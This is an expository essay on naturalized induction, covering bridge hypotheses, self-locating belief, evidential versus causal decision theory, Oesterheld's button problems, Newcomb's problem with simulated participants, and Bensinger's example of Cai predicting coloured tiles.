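# Naturalized Induction: How an Agent Inside the World Locates Itself Among Possible Worlds

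## What an agent inside the world has to infer

Naturalized induction is the problem of assigning probabilities to descriptions of the world when the reasoner is itself a physical part of that world. The name comes from research on the foundations of artificial intelligence, but the difficulty concerns evidence in general. A person or a robot learns from observations, and each observation is also a physical event that happens to a particular arrangement of matter. A purely physical description of the world covers all such arrangements but does not identify any of them as the reasoner. The reasoner has to supply that identification before it can use its observations to judge which description is true.

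### Bayes' rule over world models

On the standard Bayesian account of learning, a reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. In naturalized induction the hypotheses are *world models*: complete candidate descriptions of the physical world, told from no one's point of view. A world model might consist of the laws of a universe together with its state at every moment. In toy cases it can be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed local rule. The models exclude one another, and only one of them is actual. For a world model $w$ and evidence $e$, Bayes' rule is

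$$P(w \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(e \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $P(e \mid w)$ is the likelihood (how probable the evidence is if $w$ is the actual world), and $P(w \mid e)$ is the posterior.

If $e$ is a plain fact about the world, such as "at least one star explodes", the rule works, because anyone given $w$ can check whether a star explodes in it. But an agent's evidence has the form "I observe $o$", where $o$ might be a string of numbers from a camera, and neither "I" nor $o$ has a counterpart in $w$. The description $w$ has no point of view, so nothing in it is marked as "I", and it contains particles and fields rather than data. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, calls this a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". The likelihood of "I observe $o$" has no definite value until the agent has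 some way to find itself in $w$ and read its observations off the matter there. A *bridge hypothesis* is an uncertain, revisable claim about how to do both.

Most formal theories of learning avoid the problem because they leave the agent out of the world. They describe a *Cartesian agent*, which is separate from its environment and connected to it only by an input channel and an output channel. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that plans over all computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. For a Cartesian agent the likelihood is easy to define, because the input channel already identifies which observations are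 the agent's. Every hypothesis is a program that writes symbols to that channel, so the probability of $o$ is the probability that the program writes $o$ there.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or go. The picture is inaccurate when the agent's own workings affect the result. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a box of ten prizes that normally yields one prize per agent. An agent can crack the box and take all ten, but this requires a very large amount of computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The Cartesian set-up leaves out the heat from the agent's thinking because the environment receives only the agent's chosen output.

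### Five possible worlds

Oesterheld introduces the inference with a small example. There are five world models, $w_1$ to $w_5$, each with prior probability 1/5, and the agent observes $o$. Two of the worlds, $w_1$ and $w_2$, contain no agents at all. In $w_3$ no agent observes $o$. Each of the remaining two, $w_4$ and $w_5$, contains exactly one agent that observes $o$. The likelihood is therefore 0 for the first three worlds and 1 for the other two, and

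$$P(w_4 \mid o) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{5}}{0 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

with the same result for $w_5$.

The calculation is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, except that it replaces "I observe $o$" with "some agent observes $o$". This substitution is harmless only because of how Oesterheld set up the example, and small changes to the example make it matter.

The agent has to infer which possible worlds contain it. A world of nothing but rocks clearly does not, but other cases depend on the standard for an *instantiation*, a physical process in a world model that counts as running the agent's program. Suppose $w_3$ contains a machine that receives the same signal as the agent and runs a slightly different program. If the machine qualifies as an instantiation, $w_3$ has likelihood 1 as well, and the three surviving worlds get probability 1/3 each. If it does not,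 the other two worlds keep probability 1/2 each. The physical facts about $w_3$ are the same in both cases.

The agent has to infer which thing in those worlds it is. Because $w_4$ and $w_5$ each contain exactly one candidate, an agent that learned which world was actual would also learn which body was its own. If $w_4$ also contained a second observer of $o$, in a different room, the agent could know everything about $w_4$ and still not know which room it was in.

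*How do several copies count?* A *copy* is one of several instantiations that have the same evidence. Suppose $w_4$ and $w_5$ have equal priors, and $w_4$ contains one copy while $w_5$ contains a thousand. If a world's likelihood depends only on whether it contains at least one copy, the posterior is still 1/2 for each. If the likelihood is proportional to the number of copies, the posterior of $w_5$ is 1000/1001. Both rules have defenders, and the study of such questions is called anthropics, or anthropic reasoning.

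### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

The case of the two rooms has a well-known precedent. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) imagines two gods who inhabit the same world and know every proposition true of it. Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so the gods know exactly which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each still has something to learn even though he knows every fact about what the world is like.

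A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The term comes from John Perry. Lewis wanted to extend it to all belief, arguing that an ordinary belief about the world also locates the believer, but among possible worlds instead of within one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses the narrower sense.

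Making the world models more detailed does not remove the need for the extra category. Lewis considered the proposal that there are two worlds, $W$ and $V$, alike in every quality, in which the gods have traded places, so that a god who does not know which mountain is his does not know whether he lives in $W$ or in $V$. He rejected it because the god on the tallest mountain could know that his world is $W$ and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on. This matters for naturalized induction because adding detail is the obvious engineering fix, and a longer description of the world, however much it includes about which individual is which, does not tell a reader which individual the reader is.

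Lewis's own remedy was to change the objects that receive probabilities. In place of worlds he used *centered worlds*, which one can take as pairs $(w, i)$ of a world and an inhabitant of it. The probability of a world is then the sum over its centers:

$$P(w \mid o) = \sum_i P(w, i \mid o)$$

Some decisions depend on where an agent is within its world as well as on which world is actual. In an example Lewis borrowed from Perry, an amnesiac named Lingens is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and the other in the Widener library. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. Both amnesiacs exist in the same world, so Lingens cannot work out which way to walk from any belief about which world is actual.

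Centered worlds give the agent's problem a clear form but do not solve it. In the five-worlds example, the agent must again decide what counts as an instantiation to determine which pairs belong on the list, and must decide how to count copies to divide probability among those pairs. Lewis thought that decision theory would need to change "very little" to accommodate the new objects, which was optimistic, at least about learning. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, a reasoner never loses a certainty, but a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon must give up that certainty at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the standard updating rules need some amendment for self-locating beliefs, and describes several rival proposals.

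The agent also cannot first work out which world it is in and then find its own place in that world. Titelbaum (2008) observes in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* that someone who learns self-locating information typically also learns something about the world. For example, a passenger on a long flight who learns that it is now 6 p.m. also learns that the flight lands after 6 p.m.

### Where the posterior enters a decision

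An agent wants these probabilities in order to act, and the two main theories of rational choice use them differently. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news, by ordinary conditional probability. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells it to choose the act that would cause the best expected result. With $U(w)$ for the value of a world and $a$ for an available act, the rules are

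$$\text{EDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid o, a)\,U(w)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a))\,U(w)$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It represents an intervention that sets the act to $a$ and cuts the links between the act and its causes.

Everitt and colleagues bring out the difference by separating off a hidden state $s$, the part of the world that the agent cannot see and that its act does not affect. A CDT agent weighs each hidden state by $P(s \mid o)$, whatever act it is considering. An EDT agent treats the act as further evidence and uses

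$$P(s \mid o, a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, o)\,P(s \mid o)}{\sum_{s'} P(a \mid s', o)\,P(s' \mid o)}$$

The posterior $P(s \mid o)$ appears in both, so both theories need an answer to naturalized induction before they can recommend anything. EDT in fact needs the answer twice. The factor $P(a \mid s, o)$ is the probability that *I* do $a$ if the hidden state is $s$, and to fill it in the agent must again find itself in the world and see what it does there. (The formula also requires that every act have some positive probability, since nobody can condition on an act they are certain not to perform.)

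Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which EDT and CDT agents choose differently. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. For an EDT agent, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability $p$ to the million being there, whatever it chooses. Its expected value is $p$ million dollars for taking the opaque box alone and $1,000 more for taking both, so it takes both.

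Defenders of CDT say that an act under an agent's direct control should not change the agent's opinion about things the act does not cause. Defenders of EDT reply that an act which is more likely in some hidden states than in others is evidence about the hidden state, even if it does not cause that state. Newcomb's problem tends to make EDT look good, so Everitt and colleagues also give a case that makes CDT look better. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone offers the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of having one. Under EDT the agent should therefore not pet the kitten, while under CDT it should.

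In the five-worlds example, Oesterheld supposes that the one agent observing $o$ performs act $a_1$ in $w_4$ and act $a_2$ in $w_5$. Then $P(w_4 \mid o, a_1) = 1$ and $P(w_5 \mid o, a_2) = 1$, so an EDT agent that prefers $w_4$ performs $a_1$. This result depends on each world having only one candidate for the agent making the decision. Oesterheld then constructs two problems about whether to press a button, and in both the right act depends on whether a second, similar agent counts as the one deciding.

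### How the problem got its name

Rob Bensinger introduced naturalized induction to a wide audience in a series of LessWrong forum posts from late 2013 to March 2014. The series grew out of Facebook notes by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the opening post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Bensinger traced the problem to the leading formal models of induction, which do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. He mainly criticized Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable sequence of observations and favours the simple ones. His later encyclopedia entry, *Naturalized Induction*, divides the problem into five parts. Two of these are anthropics, which the entry describes as "conditioning on the reasoner's existence", and finding reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses.

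In a January 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares tried to work out what a precise statement of the problem would look like. Solomonoff had specified a set of possible environments, a way of scoring predictions in each, and a distribution over the environments. Soares found all three hard to adapt to an agent inside its environment. Almost no computer program contains a given agent, so it would be strange to test the agent against every program. But restricting the test to programs that contain the agent requires a definition of "contain", and intuitions about what that means had been difficult to formalize. Scoring is also awkward, because the agent can build new sensors or alter the environment to make it easier to predict. Finally, a preference for simple hypotheses is harder to define over "possible realities" than over programs.

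*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later made the problem part of a larger programme. It surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are smaller than their environment and made of the same stuff. Its open problems about world models include naturalized induction, described as the agent's need to "incorporate its model of itself into its world-model". It lists anthropic reasoning, the problem of how many copies of oneself exist, separately, whereas Bensinger had included it in naturalized induction. Oesterheld, writing between the two, also set anthropics aside and took identifying the agent to be the central difficulty. I think the sources suggest that Bensinger's wider usage is better, since a posterior over world models depends on both problems, and an agent cannot count its copies until it has decided what would qualify as a copy.

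## Two button problems in which identity decides what is safe

Oesterheld constructed two decision problems to show how much can depend on which physical things an agent counts as itself. Each problem has two similar agents with the same utility function, so they value every outcome equally. Each agent is alone in a room with a button. If agent 1 presses hers, it creates 1 utilon (one unit of whatever the agents value). If agent 2 presses hers, it creates −50 utilons. The deciding agent knows that agent 1 is an instantiation of her, but not whether agent 2 is one too.

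In *One Button Per World* the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual, so counting agent 2 as herself changes which world the agent should believe is actual. In *One Button Per Agent* the two agents live in the same world, so counting agent 2 as herself changes only who in that world she might be.

### One Button Per World

Suppose the two worlds have equal priors of 1/2 and that leaving the button alone is worth 0. The agent's evidence $o$ is that she exists and sees a button. World 1 gives this evidence a likelihood of 1, since agent 1 is an instantiation of her. If agent 2 is one as well, world 2 also gives it a likelihood of 1, the probabilities stay at 1/2 each, and pressing is worth

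$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-50) = -24.5$$

If agent 2 is not an instantiation of the agent, then nobody in world 2 is the agent. The likelihood of world 2 is therefore 0, so Bayes' rule eliminates it, and pressing is worth +1. Both calculations use the same physical description of world 2.

CDT and EDT give the same advice here, because whichever world is actual contains only one agent with a button. An EDT agent must consider whether pressing is evidence about which world is actual, since agent 1 might be more inclined to press than agent 2. But agent 1 would have to be more than fifty times as likely to press to change EDT's advice, and two similar agents would hardly differ that much.

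An agent who is unsure about the identity question can give it a probability. Let $q$ be her prior credence that agent 2 counts as her. The likelihood of $o$ in world 2 is then $q$, and

$$P(w_2 \mid o) = \frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad \text{value of pressing} = \frac{1 - 50q}{1+q}$$

Pressing has positive expected value only if $q$ is below 1/50. The expected value is about −3.6 at $q = 1/10$ and about +0.5 at $q = 1/100$. So the agent needs to be more than 98 percent sure that agent 2 is not her. If the possible loss were a million utilons, she would need to be sure to within one part in a million.

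A more obvious calculation, which averages the two verdicts with weight $q$ on −24.5 and weight $1-q$ on +1, gives a different threshold. It favors pressing whenever $q$ is below 2/51, or about 4 percent. The two methods disagree because the agent's own existence is evidence about $q$. If agent 2 counts, both worlds contain the agent, and if not, only one does, so finding that she exists raises her credence that agent 2 counts from $q$ to $2q/(1+q)$. An agent who starts at 1/2 ends at 2/3. Averaging gives the right threshold if she uses the raised credence as the weight. It is odd that noticing one's own existence should support a more generous standard of identity. Someone who thinks such standards are a conceptual matter might refuse to update them on this kind of evidence, and would then use 2/51.

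### One Button Per Agent

Now both agents live in the same world. Like Lewis's two gods, the agent may know everything about that world and still not know which of the two she is.

A CDT agent considers only what her own press would cause. If her credence that she is agent 2 is $r$, pressing is worth $(1-r) - 50r = 1 - 51r$, so she presses only if $r$ is below 1/51. If agent 2 does not qualify as an instantiation, $r$ is 0 and pressing is worth +1. If agent 2 does qualify, and nothing favours either candidate, $r$ is 1/2 and pressing is again worth −24.5. (For an agent who is unsure whether agent 2 qualifies, the value of $r$ depends on the rule for counting copies.)

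An EDT agent may refuse to press even if she is certain that she is agent 1. Her own choice tells her something about what a similar agent will choose. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which her pressing raises the probability that the other agent presses:

$$\Delta = P(\text{other presses} \mid \text{I press}) - P(\text{other presses} \mid \text{I do not press})$$

For an agent who knows she is agent 1, pressing is better than not pressing by $1 - 50\Delta$. She presses only if $\Delta$ is less than 1/50. If the two agents always do the same thing, $\Delta$ is 1 and pressing is worse by 49.

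One can combine both kinds of uncertainty. If the link between the agents is equally strong in both directions, the EDT advantage of pressing is

$$(1-r)(1 - 50\Delta) + r(\Delta - 50)$$

With $\Delta = 0$ this reduces to the CDT value, $1 - 51r$. With $\Delta = 1$ it equals −49 for every value of $r$. An EDT agent whose counterpart always acts as she does therefore doesn't need to decide which of the two she is, but a CDT agent in the same position does. Oesterheld concludes that, in general, a CDT agent must believe she might be some other agent in order to take into account control over that agent's actions.

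| Advantage of pressing over not pressing | Agent 2 counts as the agent | Agent 2 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per World, CDT or EDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT, agents always act alike | −49 | −49 |

Agents do not have to be very similar for $\Delta$ to reach 1/50. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) works out a comparable threshold for a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Alice does not know what fraction of people like her would cooperate. Her prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched $n$ of them, half of whom cooperated, and she treats her own choice as one more observation, so $\Delta = 1/(n+1)$. With Neal's million-dollar stakes, an EDT agent cooperates unless she has the equivalent of about a thousand observations. With the stakes of the button problem, she refuses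 to press if she has fewer than 49.

In the same model, the correlation disappears if Alice already knows the exact fraction and believes that each person chooses independently. Her choice is then no evidence about Sue's, so $\Delta$ is 0. Neal thinks that Alice should defect with or without the correlation, because her choice has no influence on Sue's, and says that people are tempted by EDT reasoning mainly when they are unclear about the causes of their decisions. If Neal is right, an agent who knows she is agent 1 should press, and the only good reason not to press is that she might be agent 2.

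### The likeness to Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld points out that One Button Per Agent is essentially Newcomb's problem for someone who might be part of the prediction. Agent 1 corresponds to the participant in front of the real boxes, agent 2 to the predictor's simulation of that participant, and pressing to taking both boxes. Pressing gains $1,000 if the agent is the real participant and costs $1 million if she is the simulation, because the predictor will then leave the opaque box empty. The loss is 1,000 times the gain instead of 50 times, so the CDT threshold falls from 1/51 to 1/1001 and the EDT threshold from 1/50 to 1/1000.

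Aaronson gave an early version of this argument in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He proposed that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A participant can base her choice on anything, such as whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters. He concluded that a reliable predictor must reproduce the participant's whole mind. In his view, the participant therefore cannot tell whether she is the original, and she should take one box.

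A commenter on the post replied that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a participant knew and accepted it. This seems a good objection to the claim that prediction *requires* a copy. Such a predictor could be very accurate without creating a second agent that the participant might be, and a CDT agent would then take both boxes.

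Neal accepts that crude predictions do not need a copy, and so gives different advice for different predictors. Against one that sorts people into statistical categories, he would take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect accuracy is possible only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, and on a functionalist view of consciousness such a simulation is itself a conscious being. The participant should then have credence 1/2 that she is the simulation. By CDT, taking one box is better by

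$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\$1{,}000{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\$1{,}000) = \$499{,}500$$

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same calculation. Neal finds that under EDT the advantage is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, which for a nearly perfect predictor is about twice the CDT figure. He explains the factor of two by noting that two participants make the choice. The CDT agent counts the effect of one choice, while the EDT agent expects both choices to be the same. The button figures, −24.5 and −49, differ by a factor of two for the same reason.

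The argument works only if the simulation cares what happens to the real participant. Neal notes that a simulation who will soon cease to exist, and who is indifferent to the real participant's money, has nothing to gain from either choice. A CDT agent with these selfish preferences should decide as if she were real and take both boxes. He thinks such indifference would be bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, in a being who always thinks she might be the real participant. The button problems avoid this difficulty because Oesterheld gives both agents the same utility function.

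The same identity question arises here. Neal observes that if detailed simulation produces only a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experience, then the participant knows she is not the simulation, because she knows she is not a zombie. Her credence $r$ drops to 0, and CDT again favours taking both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a broader view, that perhaps an agent should identify with a prediction of her behaviour even if the predictor runs no simulation. The reason would be that whether something might be her should depend only on how it functions or behaves. A commenter on Oesterheld's post recalls a related remark by Stuart Armstrong, that it should make no difference whether someone simulates you or predicts you in some other way.

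Their method can be applied to the buttons. They model a predictor with 75 percent accuracy as tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails, and filling the box at random on heads. Suppose similarly that agent 2 does whatever agent 1 does with probability $\Delta$, and otherwise acts at random. A CDT agent can treat $\Delta$ as the probability that agent 2 contains a simulation of her. If she divides her credence in proportion to the expected number of copies, her credence in being the simulation is $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, and the expected value of pressing is $(1 - 50\Delta)/(1+\Delta)$. She then presses only if $\Delta$ is below 1/50, which is also the EDT threshold.

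So a CDT agent can behave like an EDT agent if she takes a broad enough view of who she might be. Cooper and colleagues look for self-locating beliefs that would justify a good policy, but anyone who thinks beliefs should depend only on evidence will want a reason to hold them other than the policy they justify. The correlation between two agents' actions is a poor reason by itself, since two different people can act alike.

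Participants who count as the same agent also need not make the same choice every time. Neal describes a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If each participant independently takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983, the expected winnings are eight cents higher than if everyone always takes one box. Neal uses this gain to reject the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must choose once for all of them. There is no such gain in One Button Per Agent, because if both agents press independently with probability $p$, the expected total is $p - 50p = -49p$, which is highest when $p$ is 0.

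### What "safe" means

Oesterheld calls the button in One Button Per World "safe" if agent 2 is not an instantiation, because the agent can then infer that world 2 is not actual. A reader asked whether this meant only that the agent is not in world 2, and that world 2 might still exist. Oesterheld answered that he meant world 2 does not exist. The agent believes that exactly one of the two worlds is actual, so if she is in world 1, there is no world 2.

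The inference is valid, but one of its premises is a judgment about identity. Suppose someone sets up the problem a hundred times, tossing a fair coin each time to decide which of the two worlds to create. Every agent believes that agent 1 is an instantiation of her and that agent 2 is not, so she is certain that her button is safe and presses it. About fifty of them are agent 1 and create 1 utilon each, while the rest are agent 2 and create −50 each. The average result is about −24.5, which is what each agent would have expected from pressing if she had counted agent 2 as an instantiation of her too.

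Someone who holds the strict verdict can reply that the fifty losses do not result from *her* decision. If the verdict is correct, *she* gets +1 every time she presses, and the agents in world 2 have mistaken themselves for someone else. That is true, but it does not help an agent who cannot check whether she is one of them.

A button is safe if world 2 is not actual, because then pressing it cannot do the harm. The agent might have good evidence for this, such as seeing a star through her window that exists only in world 1. But a button can also seem safe because she has given world 2 a probability of 0 after deciding that agent 2 is not her, and then it is only as safe as that decision is reliable. If she wrongly counts agent 2 as herself, she gives up 1 utilon, while if she wrongly excludes agent 2, she may lose 50 by pressing. An agent who is unsure about the standard should therefore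 keep $q$ above 0, and with these payoffs even a small doubt is enough to stop her pressing.

This advice assumes that $q$ is a credence about a question with a correct answer. Oesterheld suspects there may be no correct answer, because he doubts there is an objective fact about whether a physical process runs a given algorithm.

### Whether the agents can tell themselves apart

The window would remove the problem, because an agent in world 2 would look out and see no star. One Button Per Agent also stops being a problem if agent 1's room is blue, agent 2's is red, and both agents know which colour goes with which button. Agent 1 can then press, agent 2 can refrain, and together they get +1.

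So the problems are difficult only if the agents lack evidence of this kind. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, similarly points out that a predictor's simulation would no longer serve its purpose if the simulated person could tell that she was in a simulation.

But if neither agent has evidence that distinguishes her from the other, it is hard to see how an agent could reasonably conclude "agent 2 is not me". Agent 2 has the same evidence and reasons similarly, so she would probably reach the same conclusion, and she would be wrong. If she is an exact copy, with the same program and observations, the conclusion looks indefensible. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of self-locating beliefs "faithful" only if, among other things, it gives an agent some credence of being any exact copy that has a chance of existing. A faithful theory rules out $r = 0$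 when agent 2 is an exact copy in the same world.

In the remaining cases, agent 2 is similar but not identical. Her program might differ in some detail, she might run on different hardware, or she might be a zombie. These are the cases Oesterheld needs, and in them the problems are well posed as questions about what counts as an instantiation. But the difference can guide the agent's choice only if she can detect it in herself. If agent 1 can inspect her own program and knows that agent 2 runs a different one, she has evidence as good as a coloured wall, and it is reasonable for her to rule out world 2. If she cannot, she is relying on the difference without knowing which of the two agents she is.

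Evidence that tells an agent which one she is does not always settle what she should do, because the agents' choices may remain linked. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can tell which one she is, but her policy still depends on the other's. In a similar version of One Button Per Agent, agent 2 would ignore her shoes and always do what agent 1 does. Agent 1 knows who she is from her own shoes. Under CDT she should press, which gives a total of −49, but under EDT she should not.

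### Objections in the discussion of the post

One commenter thought that updateless decision theory had already dealt with the problem. Under that theory, an agent chooses the policy that is best according to her prior, without first working out where she is. Oesterheld agreed that such theories avoid the problem, and said that his reason for looking beyond ordinary EDT was different from the usual ones.

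Another commenter offered what he considered a much better problem for EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not. If she pays after receiving the letter, there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays, although she would have committed beforehand to refusing.

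Oesterheld replied that even an ordinary EDT agent might refuse to pay if she considered that she could be in the predictor's simulation. The predictor must find out how she would respond before deciding whether to send the letter, so a simulated homeowner might see it whether or not the rumour was true. For her, paying would be no evidence about termites. The case shows that an EDT agent can also need a view about who she might be, even when her choice is closely linked to the predictor's. It does not show that the button problems are less serious.

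The most far-reaching objection concerned Oesterheld's doubt that instantiation is objective. A commenter argued that if it is not objective whether an algorithm exists somewhere, then the existence of agents is not objective either, and no decision theory can be objectively correct. Oesterheld accepted some relativism about decision theory. He compared decision theories to priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which people use to justify other things but cannot justify. The commenter replied that a starting point can be right or wrong about reality even if nobody can prove it.

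The commenter's distinction between truth and proof seems right, but it does not give the agent a value for $q$. Even if there is a fact about whether agent 2 counts as her, she still needs some reason to be more than 98 percent confident that agent 2 does not before she presses.

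## Bridge hypotheses: linking experience to physics

Before the agent in a button problem can ask whether agent 2 is her, she needs some rule for reading "I see a button" off the matter in a room. A world model describes particles or tiles rather than colours and sounds, so an agent that wants to predict its own experience has to combine a world model $w$ with a bridge hypothesis $b$. Since it is unsure which bridge is right, it averages over them:

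$$P(o \mid w) = \sum_b P(b \mid w)\,P(o \mid w, b)$$

Evidence therefore supports or counts against a world and a bridge as a pair. If a pair predicts the wrong colour, the physics or the bridge may be wrong, and that one observation is not enough to tell which.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel likewise argue that a Cartesian agent must supplement the laws of physics with "bridge rules" that specify its location in the universe.

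### Cai and the coloured patches

Bensinger's main example, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, is an imaginary agent named Cai. Cai receives a series of colours, which are cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M), and has to predict the next four:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai believes that it lives in a closed 3×3 grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and what it does next depends only on its own shade and on the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre. Four tiles share an edge with the centre, and the colours Cai sees come in groups of four, so it conjectures that each group gives the colours of the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It never sees the corner tiles and has to infer their colours.

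That conjecture is already part of a bridge. Cai still needs to know which shade produces which colour, and what laws govern how the tiles change. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all sixteen colours.

Under Hypothesis A the bridge is simple. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, in every direction. The physics is more complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black. (That last clause keeps Cai itself black.)

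Hypothesis B's only law is that adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades. The extra complexity is in the bridge, which is the same as A's except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

"Exchange" means that at each step every grey tile touching a white one turns white, and every white tile touching a grey one turns grey, so one grey tile can become two. In the table below, the bottom row of tiles and the centre are always black, and any tile not mentioned is white. The table's last row comes from running each set of laws forward one more step.

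| Group | Colours | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | CYYY | north-east corner grey | north-east corner grey |
| 3 | CYCM | east grey, north black | east and north grey |
| 4 | CYYY | north-east corner grey | both northern corners grey |
| 5 (predicted) | A: CYCM, B: CMCM | east grey, north black | west, north and east grey |

The hypotheses first differ in the third group. The northern tile, which has just had a white corner on one side and a grey corner on the other, turns black under A and grey under B. Black looks cyan to Cai, and so does grey on the northern tile, so Cai sees the same colours under both hypotheses. But under B there is now a second grey tile, and this grey reaches the north-west corner in the fourth group and the western tile in the fifth. Cai should therefore expect the eighteenth colour to be yellow under A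 and magenta under B.

If it is yellow, Cai can still keep B by adding another exception to the bridge, that a grey tile to the west looks yellow. Call the amended hypothesis B+. From the fourth group on, its grid alternates between two states, which look like CYYY and CYCM. The colours alternate in the same way under A, so no later colour can distinguish A from B+. But the two hypotheses describe different worlds, since A always has exactly one grey tile, while B+ alternates between two and three. An agent that wanted the world to contain more grey tiles would need to know which hypothesis is true.

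### The price of a complicated bridge

When the data cannot decide, the prior has to. A simplicity prior of Solomonoff's kind gives a pair a weight of 2 to the power of minus its total length in bits, with the physics and the bridge both included:

$$P(w, b) \propto 2^{-(L(w) + L(b))}$$

(Hutter has proposed a related sum, which adds the length of a theory to the length of a description of the observer's location in it.) The lengths below are invented, only to illustrate how the prior trades one kind of complexity against the other.

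| Hypothesis | Physics (bits) | Bridge (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| B+ | 25 | 26 | 51 |

B's exception makes the bridge 8 bits longer but the physics 15 bits shorter, so B starts out 128 times as probable as A. If these three are the only candidates, then after four groups B has a probability of about 98.8 percent, A about 0.8 percent and B+ about 0.4 percent. If the fifth group is CYCM, that rules out B and leaves A with a probability of 2/3 and B+ with 1/3. These probabilities then stay the same however long Cai watches.

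This calculation penalizes a bit of bridge hypothesis as much as a bit of physics. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, worried that a designer who separates the two categories might set the penalties wrongly. The worry is justified, because the relative penalty can change which hypothesis is more probable. If each bit of bridge hypothesis counts as $\lambda$ bits, A's total penalty is $40 + 10\lambda$ bits and B's is $25 + 18\lambda$, so A becomes more probable than B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.875.

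A good reason to keep $\lambda$ at 1 is that Cai's beliefs then don't depend on where its designer draws the line between the bridge and the physical world. Suppose that a dark film covers Cai's northern side and makes grey tiles look black. One designer might count the film as part of Cai's senses, and so as part of the bridge, while another might count it as one more physical object. If $\lambda$ were not 1, the film would be penalized differently in each case, and Cai would reach different conclusions about the world.

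Bensinger describes what happens if the balance is wrong in either direction. If complicated bridges are penalized too little, an agent can believe that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. The physics in this hypothesis is minimal, and nearly all the complexity is in the bridges.

If every bit counts equally, the apricot hypothesis soon becomes long, because its bridge has to list the data. Recording one of three colours takes about 1.6 bits, so the sixteen colours so far take about 25 bits. That is less than the whole of A or B, so the apricot hypothesis might be shorter overall at this stage. After ten groups the list takes 63 bits, while A has not grown. The list is also useless for prediction, since there is an equally long version for each of the 81 possible next groups. A commenter on the post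 made the same point about a rock that encodes a mind under some arbitrary scheme. An agent that believed it was the rock would find its bridge wrong within a few steps, and would have to give up the belief if it was doing induction at all.

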